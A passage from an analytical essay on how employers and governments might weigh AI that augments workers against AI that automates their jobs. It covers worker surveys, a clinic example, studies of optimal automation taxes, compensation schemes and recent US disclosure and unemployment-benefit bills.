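None of these criteria requires asking workers what they want. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations on 844 computer tasks from their work. Workers first considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their jobs, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want AI to do the task for them completely. Fifty-two AI experts rated how well AI could do the same tasks in early 2025.

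On average, workers leaned toward automation for 46.1 percent of the tasks, most often because it would free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, they did so for only 17.1 percent. One art director wanted help with tedious parts of the workflow but "no content creation."

The researchers also asked how much a person should be involved, using a five-level scale:

- H1: AI does the task alone.
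- H2: AI needs a little help from a person.
- H3: The person and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: AI needs a person's input to complete the task.
- H5: AI cannot work without a person's continuous involvement.

They treat H1 and H2 as suited to automation and the other levels to augmentation. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted H3. Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9 percent of tasks, and for 47.5 percent workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Financial examiners, for example, mostly wanted H4, while the experts mostly chose H1.

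The experts' ratings are already out of date. They placed mathematicians at H5, and AI has since become far better at mathematics. As AI improves, the levels experts assign should fall, and the gap between what workers want and what employers could do without workers will probably widen.

Shao and colleagues combined workers' wishes with the experts' view of AI's abilities to sort the tasks into four zones.

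| | AI is more capable | AI is less capable |
|---|---|---|
| Workers are keener on automation | "Green light": 43.1% of tasks | "R&D opportunity": 12.7% |
| Workers are less keen | "Red light": 31.6% | "Low priority": 12.6% |

They then matched the tasks to companies backed by Y Combinator, a startup investor. About 41 percent of the matches fell in the two zones where workers were less keen. They call this a mismatch, but those zones contain about 44 percent of the tasks, so the startups seem to be ignoring workers' wishes rather than going against them.

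The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as income and attitudes to AI, only about 5 percent of the remaining variation in ratings came from differences between tasks, and most of it came from people disagreeing about the same task. Tasks also averaged at most about eight ratings each. An employer would do better to ask its own staff than to look up their occupation in the results.

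It also matters which staff the employer asks. Tax preparers rated scheduling appointments with clients 5 out of 5 for automation, the highest score of any task in the survey. Secretaries gave only 1.67 to a task that includes setting schedules and keeping track of clerical staff's work. Scheduling takes tax preparers away from their main work, but it is part of the job for many secretaries. The clinic's doctors and clerks would probably disagree about tool B in the same way. People earning under $30,000 were also less keen on automation than every higher income group, once the researchers allowed for other differences.

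The survey would have missed tool A because it asked people only about tasks they already do. Nurses had no chance to say they would like to diagnose.

Even so, workers know which parts of their jobs they enjoy, and employers have little reason to protect those parts. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* gives some cause for concern.

Workers in this 2026 study associated the tasks AI is likely to affect with creativity, autonomy and good feelings, and the tasks it is unlikely to affect with meeting people and building relationships. Evidence of this kind is still limited. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), which measures how pointless workers find their tasks, has 620 ratings of 171 tasks, an average of fewer than four per task.

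Korinek and Stiglitz argue that firms neglect workers' enjoyment of work because wages don't fully reflect it, and that it deserves more weight as people's material needs are met. A loss of pay should usually matter more than a dull task for a clerk on $40,000, but the reverse could easily be true for a doctor on $200,000.

### Questions in a useful order

An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute admits that reliable ways of telling AI that complements labor from AI that saves it "are hard to come by." Its author works at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has tried to develop some. No checklist will remove the guesswork, but an employer, developer or funder can avoid some of the mistakes above by asking questions in this order:

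1. Does the tool make the product or service better or cheaper, or does it mainly make workers easier to replace? If it only makes them easier to replace, there is no gain to set against the harm.
2. Who gains and who loses, how many people are in each group, and what do they earn now? This should include people at competing firms and people who would otherwise have been hired.
3. How much would the losers really lose? That depends on whether customers will buy more, and on the workers' adaptive capacity.
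4. Will the winners compensate the losers, and is there a binding agreement to do so? If there is, choose the tool with the largest total gain. If not, give more weight to gains and losses at the bottom.
5. Could another tool, or a different design of the same one, achieve most of the gain with less harm?
6. What would the remaining job be like, and do the people who would do it want it?
7. What result would show that these answers were wrong, and what will happen then?

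The choice between the clinic's tools depends on the fourth question. B is better if there is a binding agreement to share the doctors' gain with the clerks and nurses, and otherwise A is. The last question matters because nobody can predict all this reliably. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest committing in advance to measures that take effect once a technology's impact is clear. For example, the clinic could promise to top up the clerks' pay if they were earning less a year later.

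An employer shouldn't answer these questions alone. Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) include a similar assessment of a tool's effect on jobs, based on signs of opportunity and risk. The organization acknowledges that companies seek some of these risks to make a profit. Its *Learn About the Guidelines* therefore advises involving affected workers and their representatives and giving them real influence.

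A simple vote would be a poor way to decide. If only the people affected voted, tool A would pass by 30 nurses to 10 doctors, and tool B by 10 doctors to 5 clerks, even though the clerks would lose half their pay. A veto for anyone who stood to lose would block both tools, and would let doctors on $200,000 stop nurses on $80,000 from advancing. It seems fairer to give people more influence the more a tool could hurt them. The clerks should be able to insist on compensation before the clinic buys tool B. The doctors should have a strong say on whether tool A is safe for patients, but a weaker one on whether it threatens their pay.

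Korinek and Stiglitz think unions and works councils are well suited to judging how a tool will affect staff, and expect them to steer technology in their members' favor. That may not help anyone else. A nurses' union would have good reason to support tool A but little reason to defend the clerks, and it would not represent a graduate whom the clinic never hired.

Developers sell the same tool to many employers, so they can ask what happens when a whole trade adopts it. But they need customers, and the clinic's managers are the ones who pay. Public funders have more freedom. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that workers' taxes pay for much AI research, while governments rarely consider how the results will affect workers' livelihoods. A funder could require an assessment of those effects before paying for a project, and could support tools for people who are too few or too poor to make a profitable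 market.

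## Should governments steer AI toward augmentation, or compensate those who lose?

An employer can turn down a tool that would hurt its clerks, but a competitor may buy it anyway. A government can change the incentives of a whole market. It can steer, using taxes, grants or its own purchases to influence which tools companies build and buy. Or it can let companies choose, then compensate the people who lose with unemployment benefits, retraining or cash. Steering makes sense if companies tend to automate work that isn't worth automating, or if the compensation is unlikely to arrive. There is some evidence for both, but economists who have calculated how heavily to tax automation mostly arrive at a rate of a few percent, often for only a few decades.

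### Why companies might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues think the market produces too little pro-worker AI, although they admit their evidence is anecdotal because nobody has authoritative figures. They also concede that there may be nothing to correct, since pro-worker tools could be less profitable than automation, or companies could be holding back because they expect AGI to overtake such tools within a few years. But they find it more convincing that the people making these decisions have the wrong incentives.

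Korinek and Stiglitz also argue that owners can profit from machines that make well-paid workers easier to replace, even if those machines reduce output somewhat. A manager fighting a union has another reason to prefer such machines.

Developers sell what managers want to buy. The leading AI companies have built their products and sales teams around automation, and start-ups often build on those companies' platforms or hope to sell to them. Even if pro-worker tools were the better investment, the market might be slow to notice, because such tools can take years to develop while automation is ready to sell now. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the field's long-standing ambition to build AGI, which draws money and talent toward machines that need no help from people.

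The US tax code also encourages automation, because it taxes hiring people much more heavily than buying software to replace them. Suppose, using invented rates, that taxes add 25 percent to the cost of labor and 5 percent to the cost of software. A worker who costs $100 before tax then costs the firm $125, while a program that costs $110 before tax costs it $115.50. The firm saves $9.50 by automating, even though the program uses $10 more of society's resources than the worker.

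The tax argument is the easiest of these to check, and the ideology argument is the hardest. The claim about managers used to rest mostly on plausibility, but a large study now supports it.

### Which jobs firms automated after 1980

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) asked whether firms automate some work because the workers doing it are unusually well paid. Economists call the part of a wage above what the same person could earn elsewhere a rent. It might come from a union contract or from a firm that pays more to motivate its staff. Higher pay for a rare skill or a dangerous job is not a rent.

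Suppose a factory pays a welder $30 an hour, the welder could earn $20 elsewhere, and a robot can do the work for $25. The factory saves $5 an hour by switching to the robot, but the welder loses $10 an hour by moving to the other job. The economy is $5 an hour worse off, because the robot uses $25 worth of resources to replace a worker who produces only $20 worth of output elsewhere.

To find out how common this was, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much automation had reduced workers' share of income in each of 49 US industries, based on the spread of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery. They also looked at who had done each industry's routine work in 1980. From these they calculated the share of tasks that each of 500 demographic groups had lost to automation by 2016. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale had lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks, while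 people with postgraduate degrees had lost few.

They found that pay within the affected groups had fallen most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, among people who earned more than others of the same age and education. That pattern is what one would expect if firms had chosen to automate the better-paid jobs. The affected groups had also moved out of the kinds of jobs that people rarely quit, another sign that those jobs had paid a premium. On average, the automated jobs had paid about 35 percent more than the workers' alternatives.

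Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation explains 52 percent of the growth in pay inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016. Lower demand for the affected groups' labor accounts for 42 percentage points, and the loss of premium jobs for the other 10. Acemoglu says in MIT News's *Study* (Dizikes, 2026) that "you can reduce costs while reducing productivity." He and Restrepo estimate that the savings from automation raised productivity by 3 percent, but that the loss of premium jobs canceled 60 to 90 percent of that gain.

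Dizikes describes the 52 percent as a share of the growth in income inequality, which is broader than what the two economists measured. Their figure leaves out both income from capital and gaps within a group, such as a chief executive pulling ahead of other college-educated men in their fifties.

The productivity result is less certain than the inequality result. It assumes that the premium is fixed, so a welder can't keep the job by agreeing to $24 an hour. If workers and firms could always make such deals, the waste would disappear. Both results also assume that only routine tasks were automated, and the study ends before generative AI. So far, AI seems to have hurt beginners most among American workers, and beginners seldom earn such a premium, so the pattern may not repeat.

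The study does give supporters of augmentation one new argument. In the model, a tool that makes people better at tasks they already do has no direct effect of this kind, because it doesn't push anyone out of a premium job.

### How each policy would tell the tools apart

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest nine policies. Brynjolfsson doubted that any official could reliably tell augmentation from automation in advance, so it matters how much each policy requires officials to do so.

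| Policy | How it would separate augmenting tools from automating ones |
|---|---|
| Use public spending on health care and education | Officials judge the tools they pay for |
| Hire AI experts into government | The experts advise those officials |
| Fund research on how people and AI work together | Reviewers judge proposals |
| Run competitions with prizes | Judges measure entries against a goal set beforehand |
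| Tax labor and equipment equally | No sorting needed |
| Enforce antitrust law more strictly | No sorting, but new firms may have other business models |
| Give workers a say | Workers and unions judge |
| Protect workers' expertise from unpaid use in training AI | By where the training data came from, whatever the tool does |
| Loosen occupational licensing | No sorting, but less qualified workers may use AI to do more |

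Public spending is probably the most powerful of these. Government insurance programs pay for 43 percent of American health care, which cost $4.9 trillion in 2023, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. In 2009, Congress began using this power to reward hospitals for adopting electronic health records and penalize those that didn't. Within a decade, the share with such records rose from about 10 percent to nearly all. A similar program could pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI. The hospital program shows that governments can get a technology adopted, but checking whether a hospital has electronic records is much easier than checking whether AI augments workers rather than replacing them.

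Taxing labor and software equally avoids the need to sort tools that augment workers from programs that replace them. But raising the tax on software to match labor would also make tools like the Electrician's Assistant more expensive. Cutting taxes on labor would work better, because it would make replacing an electrician less attractive without discouraging firms from buying electricians better tools.

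Paying people for the expertise that goes into AI could also penalize the wrong tools. Paying the electricians whose repairs fill the Electrician's Assistant's database seems fair, but it would raise the cost of a tool that Acemoglu and colleagues present as a model. Looser licensing mainly helps expertise-leveling tools, which they acknowledge can hurt established workers. They mention that the American Medical Association has for decades resisted giving nurse practitioners wider powers.

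### What does the market fail to price?

Gans thinks this list has no clear connection to any market failure. Economists considered fossil fuels a problem because their price left out the cost of pollution. He wants a similar argument for AI that identifies a cost firms ignore and a policy that makes them take it into account. Instead he sees a "laundry list" of things the three economists would like anyway, such as more competition and more expertise in government.

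That fairly describes some of the list. But taxing labor and software unevenly is a specific distortion, and equal taxes are the obvious remedy. The study of premium jobs also identifies an ignored cost, because the factory counts the $5 it saves but not the $10 the welder loses. None of the nine policies directly addresses that cost, however, so Gans's complaint about the missing connection still partly applies there.

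Another candidate is lost customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) points out that laid-off workers spend less, and that most of the lost sales would have gone to companies other than their former employer. Suppose ten firms compete in an industry where a worker costs $100 a day and AI can do the same work for $30. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs replace only 30 percent of their pay. Each layoff then reduces the industry's sales by $35 a day. The firm that automates loses $3.50 of that, and its nine rivals lose the other $31.50.

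The firm therefore gains $66.50 from each layoff, while the ten firms together gain only $35. In the model, each additional task is harder to automate, and with these numbers every firm automates 1.9 times as much as would maximize their combined profits. All the firms can see this, but any firm that held back would lose the savings from automating and still suffer from the others' layoffs. A tax of $31.50 per automated task would correct the incentive.

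Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a universal basic income would not change firms' incentive to automate, because everyone receives it whether or not a firm automates. In their model, payments that go only to people who lose their jobs work better. The more of the lost income these payments replace, the fewer sales disappear, and if they replaced all of it, there would be no lost sales to correct.

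The mechanism is sound, but I doubt its effect is large in any single industry. Few people spend half their income on the products of one industry. If they spent 2 percent, each layoff would cost the industry $1.40 a day, which would hardly change the decision. The effect could be serious if much of the economy automated at once, though it would also depend on how owners spent their profits and whether the central bank cut interest rates. The paper has no data on any of this.

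### The case for letting machines take the work

ITIF opposes steering AI at all. It argues that living standards have risen largely because people learned to do old tasks with less labor, and that by the standard of *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, farmers should have been given a better tool for planting seeds by hand instead of tractors. In its view, if robots install cable, the electricians can produce something else, and customers can spend what they save. ITIF would help displaced workers with training but would not steer the technology. It also warns that a country that holds back automation will lose investment and jobs to countries that don't.

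This overstates what Acemoglu and colleagues want. They write that automation isn't "intrinsically undesirable" and that we should pursue both automation and collaboration. But ITIF has a good point about productivity. A government that discouraged every tool that reduced the need for some kind of worker would have blocked most of the inventions that made people richer.

The essay also argues for automating unpleasant work outside offices, citing a study of taxi drivers in Cameroon in which 73 percent had suffered lower back pain in the past year and nearly 66 percent were dissatisfied with their jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo agree with ITIF on this point more than one might expect. In an extension of their model, some jobs pay extra because they are dangerous or monotonous, and automating those jobs is efficient because it spares workers the danger or monotony.

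Firms don't choose what to automate by how much people dislike the work. ITIF's other examples include hand packers, cashiers and kitchen workers, who are mostly paid little, so replacing them with machines saves little. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right about what firms look for, firms will be slower to replace a badly paid packer than a well-paid machinist who likes the work. People who want AI to take over miserable jobs may therefore also need governments to steer it.

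### Why workers might want AI to beat them easily

The economist Benjamin Jones makes a more surprising case for automation in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). He thinks workers will do best if AI is far better than they are at the tasks it takes over. His reasoning goes like this:

1. A machine takes over a task because it does the task more cheaply.
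2. Competition lowers the price of that task, and the better the machine, the lower the price.
3. People don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, so they spend a smaller share of their income on the task.
4. They spend a larger share on whatever machines still do badly, which Jones calls bottlenecks.
5. People still do the bottleneck tasks, so that money goes to workers.

Farming is his main example. In the 18th century, 80 to 90 percent of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2 percent do. Income per worker, adjusted for inflation, is about 25 times higher. Farmers sell corn for about 10 cents a pound, but a pound of corn chips costs around $4, and much of the difference pays for work such as driving trucks and stocking shelves.

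A two-task version of the task model shows why the machine's quality matters so much. Suppose the tasks are equally important, λ is 0.5 as before, and everyone can do either task. A machine then takes over one task, and all the workers move to the other.

| Machine's cost, compared with a worker's original cost | Workers' pay (originally 100) | Share of all spending that goes to workers |
|---|---|---|
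| No machine | 100 | 100% |
| 95% | 105 | 51% |
| 50% | 167 | 65% |
| 10% | 284 | 84% |
| 1% | 361 | 95% |

When a machine is only slightly cheaper than a worker, pay rises by 5 percent and nearly half of all spending goes to the machine. When it costs a hundredth as much as a worker, pay more than triples and only 5 percent of spending goes to the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo have long worried about the first case, which they call "so-so" automation, so they and Jones largely agree about which automation is worst.

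The good result depends on workers being able to switch tasks. Suppose half of them can do only the automated task. They have to match the machine's price, so if it costs 10 percent of what they did, their pay falls from 100 to 10 while the others' rises to 284. The winners could fully compensate the losers and still have 194 each. With the machine that is only slightly cheaper than the workers, the losers lose 5 each and the winners gain just over 5, so full compensation would use up almost the entire gain. Compensation is therefore a good policy only when AI does the task much more cheaply than workers did.

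Jones acknowledges that displaced workers can struggle to move to other work. When threshing machines spread quickly through England, farm laborers lost their winter work and rioted in 1830, but they rioted little or not at all where other jobs were easier to find. He also accepts that his argument fails if AI becomes better than people at everything, because no bottlenecks would remain and the machines' owners would receive nearly all the income. He considers this far off, partly because it would require robots that could do all physical work.

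His history is less reassuring about the medium term. Workers took two centuries to move out of farming. Computers, his other example, spread during roughly the same decades that workers' share of American income fell. AI is also improving at the bottlenecks, so a displaced clerk could retrain for work that AI then takes over.

### How large a tax on automation?

The default in economic theory is not to tax machines, because maximizing output is the right rule if transfers will share out the gains. A tax on automation makes sense only when those transfers fall short. Three well-known studies explain why they might.

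*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) assumes that a government can see what people earn but not what work they can do. If it gives generous benefits to low-paid factory workers, an engineer could work a few hours a week, earn as little as they do and collect the same benefits. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between engineers and factory workers, which makes it less tempting for engineers to cut their hours and lets the government be more generous.

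In their model, people choose an occupation when they start work and can't change it. The best tax on robots is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the one after that. Once the workers who chose their jobs before automation have retired, the best tax is zero, because young people can train for something else. The plan works only if people believe it. A later government would be tempted to tax robots again to help whoever was in routine work by then, and young people who expected that would have less reason to train for other work.

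*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) also assumes that everyone faces the same income tax schedule, but it assumes much less about how the economy works. It uses measurements of how robots have changed pay at each level of income to calculate the robot tax that would best complement the income tax. A draft from April 2022 put this tax between 3.8 and 6.4 percent. The published version puts it between 1 and 3.7 percent, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). The best tax can fall as robots spread, because each additional robot may affect pay less than the one before. Werning says that supporters of a steep tax are right that robots should be taxed, but wrong about how much.

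Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a reason to tax automation that doesn't depend on caring about inequality. Displaced workers may need years to find good new jobs, and they can't easily borrow against their expected future pay. Firms automate without taking into account that they are cutting people's income at the worst time. In the model, the best tax on automation starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. With this tax, automation reaches its halfway point after 22 years instead of 16.

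| Study | When a tax improves on transfers alone | Best tax on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | The government can't tell who is stuck in routine work | 5.1%, falling to zero after three decades |
| Costinot and Werning | The income tax can't single out the workers who lose | 1% to 3.7%, possibly falling as robots spread |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow, and transfers don't cover the gap | About 5%, then 7%, then roughly zero by year 25 |

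The benefits are modest as well. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the tax is worth as much to displaced workers as a 0.8 percent rise in their spending, while other workers lose the equivalent of 0.19 percent and future generations 0.08 percent. To match that benefit with wage supplements, the government would have to pay displaced workers an average of about $20,000 each. Beraja and Zorzi note that such a program would be far larger than Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helps Americans who lose their jobs to imports. Paying $20,000 to each of the 6.1 million exposed American workers least able to adapt would cost $122 billion.

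A small tax would at least stop some of the automation worth stopping. If a machine costs $97 and a worker costs $100, a 5 percent tax makes the machine more expensive. But if the machine costs $30, the same tax wouldn't save the worker's job. It wouldn't save the welder's job either, because the robot's cost would rise only from $25 to $26.25 an hour, still well below the welder's $30. The tax would have to exceed 20 percent to make the robot more expensive. If premium jobs are the main problem, these taxes are too small to solve it.

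All three studies are about older kinds of automation, which mostly replaced routine workers. AI may instead lower the wages of better-paid office workers, which would weaken the case for taxing it to reduce inequality. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax becomes worthwhile when cognitive workers start to consider moving into manual jobs. Beraja and Zorzi's reason applies more easily to AI, especially for secretaries with little savings.

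A tax only on machines that replace people, which a model can simply assume, would also be hard to administer. A tax office would have to decide whether a company's AI subscription was helping its accountants or replacing them, and the answer could change from one month to the next.

### Would anyone pay the losers?

Compensation avoids that problem, because it only requires knowing who lost income. It is affordable in principle. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) calculates how much workers who gain from AI would have to be taxed to leave the workers it replaces no worse off. The tax rises at first as the replaced workers' pay falls, and it depends heavily on how many workers are replaced. If one worker in four loses $20,000 a year, the other three have to pay about $6,700 each. If half of all workers lose that much, the other half have to pay $20,000 each.

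Taxing owners would spread the burden further. In Atolia, Holland and Kreamer's model (*Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*), workers who can outvote owners choose to tax capital more heavily than labor and use the revenue for a partial basic income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also considers consumption taxes, which would keep raising revenue as wages' share of income fell. But people would also pay these taxes when they spent their basic income, returning part of it to the government.

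None of this guarantees that the losers will be compensated. Firms can automate in a year, while a legislature may take a decade to respond, and the losers may be too few or too scattered to win a vote. Some of the winners may also be in another country. If an American AI company replaces call-center agents in Manila, the Philippine government can't easily tax the company's profits, and American voters have little reason to share them.

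Even reliable payments would not replace everything a job provides. Brynjolfsson warned that people who live on benefits lose workers' bargaining power and can only vote or protest. They may still keep their benefits, as retirees have kept their public pensions for generations without any labor to withhold. But England's farm laborers had neither land nor votes in 1830. According to Jones, their riots added to the pressure for the Reform Act of 1832, which gave political power to the middle class.

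Work can also give people purpose and a place among colleagues, which compensation can't replace. This loss may be large for a teacher and almost nothing for a telemarketer who hated the job. Steering AI toward augmentation doesn't guarantee that workers keep these benefits either, since a person can keep a job but lose the parts that made it worth doing.

On balance, governments should rely mainly on compensation and have it in place before large losses occur. They can start steering where they don't have to guess, by ending the tax advantage of software over workers and buying better tools for public hospitals and schools. A modest, temporary tax on automation is defensible if transfers prove too small, but the theory gives little support for a heavy or permanent one.

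### What lawmakers have tried

Most of what American states enacted in 2025 and 2026 neither steers AI toward augmentation nor compensates workers who lose from it. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) describes new rules in three states that all build on existing laws requiring companies to give notice of mass layoffs.

| State | What employers must do | Status |
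|---|---|---|
| New York | Say on layoff notices whether the cuts are related to AI | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut | Say whether AI or other technology is behind job cuts, and tell applicants when AI is used in hiring | In force since October 2026 |
| California | Give notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 |

In the year after New York changed its form, no employer cited AI on it. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." But the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide that companies attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Employers may tell investors that AI is saving money but leave the box on a government form empty, or they may publicly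 blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

As of early December 2026, Congress was considering compensation but had passed none of the bills described here. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many of the proposals would create training programs. Senator Ron Wyden's bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, explains that benefits could last 52 weeks, compared with up to 26 now, once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. The extra weeks would help in a general crisis, but a secretary whose job disappeared while the rest of the economy was doing well would not get them.

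Other bills would raise money from the AI industry. Wyden has also proposed a tax on data centers (Bramwell, *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly wants companies that benefit most from AI to pay into a trust fund for workers (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). A House bill would tax AI tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, and spend the money on jobs in construction, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

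These would be taxes on AI in general, not on automation. A token costs the same whether it helps a nurse or replaces one, so a token tax could pay for compensation but would do little to steer AI toward augmentation. South Korea came closer to a tax on automation several years ago with what people often call the first robot tax, which was a cut to a tax credit for companies that invested in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an evaluation suggesting that the cut could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

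The new disclosure rules have a more basic gap because they count job losses but not reduced hiring. In the United States, the clearest sign of harm so far is that firms have hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. A company that stops recruiting graduates because AI does their work doesn't have to file a notice, because it hasn't laid anyone off.
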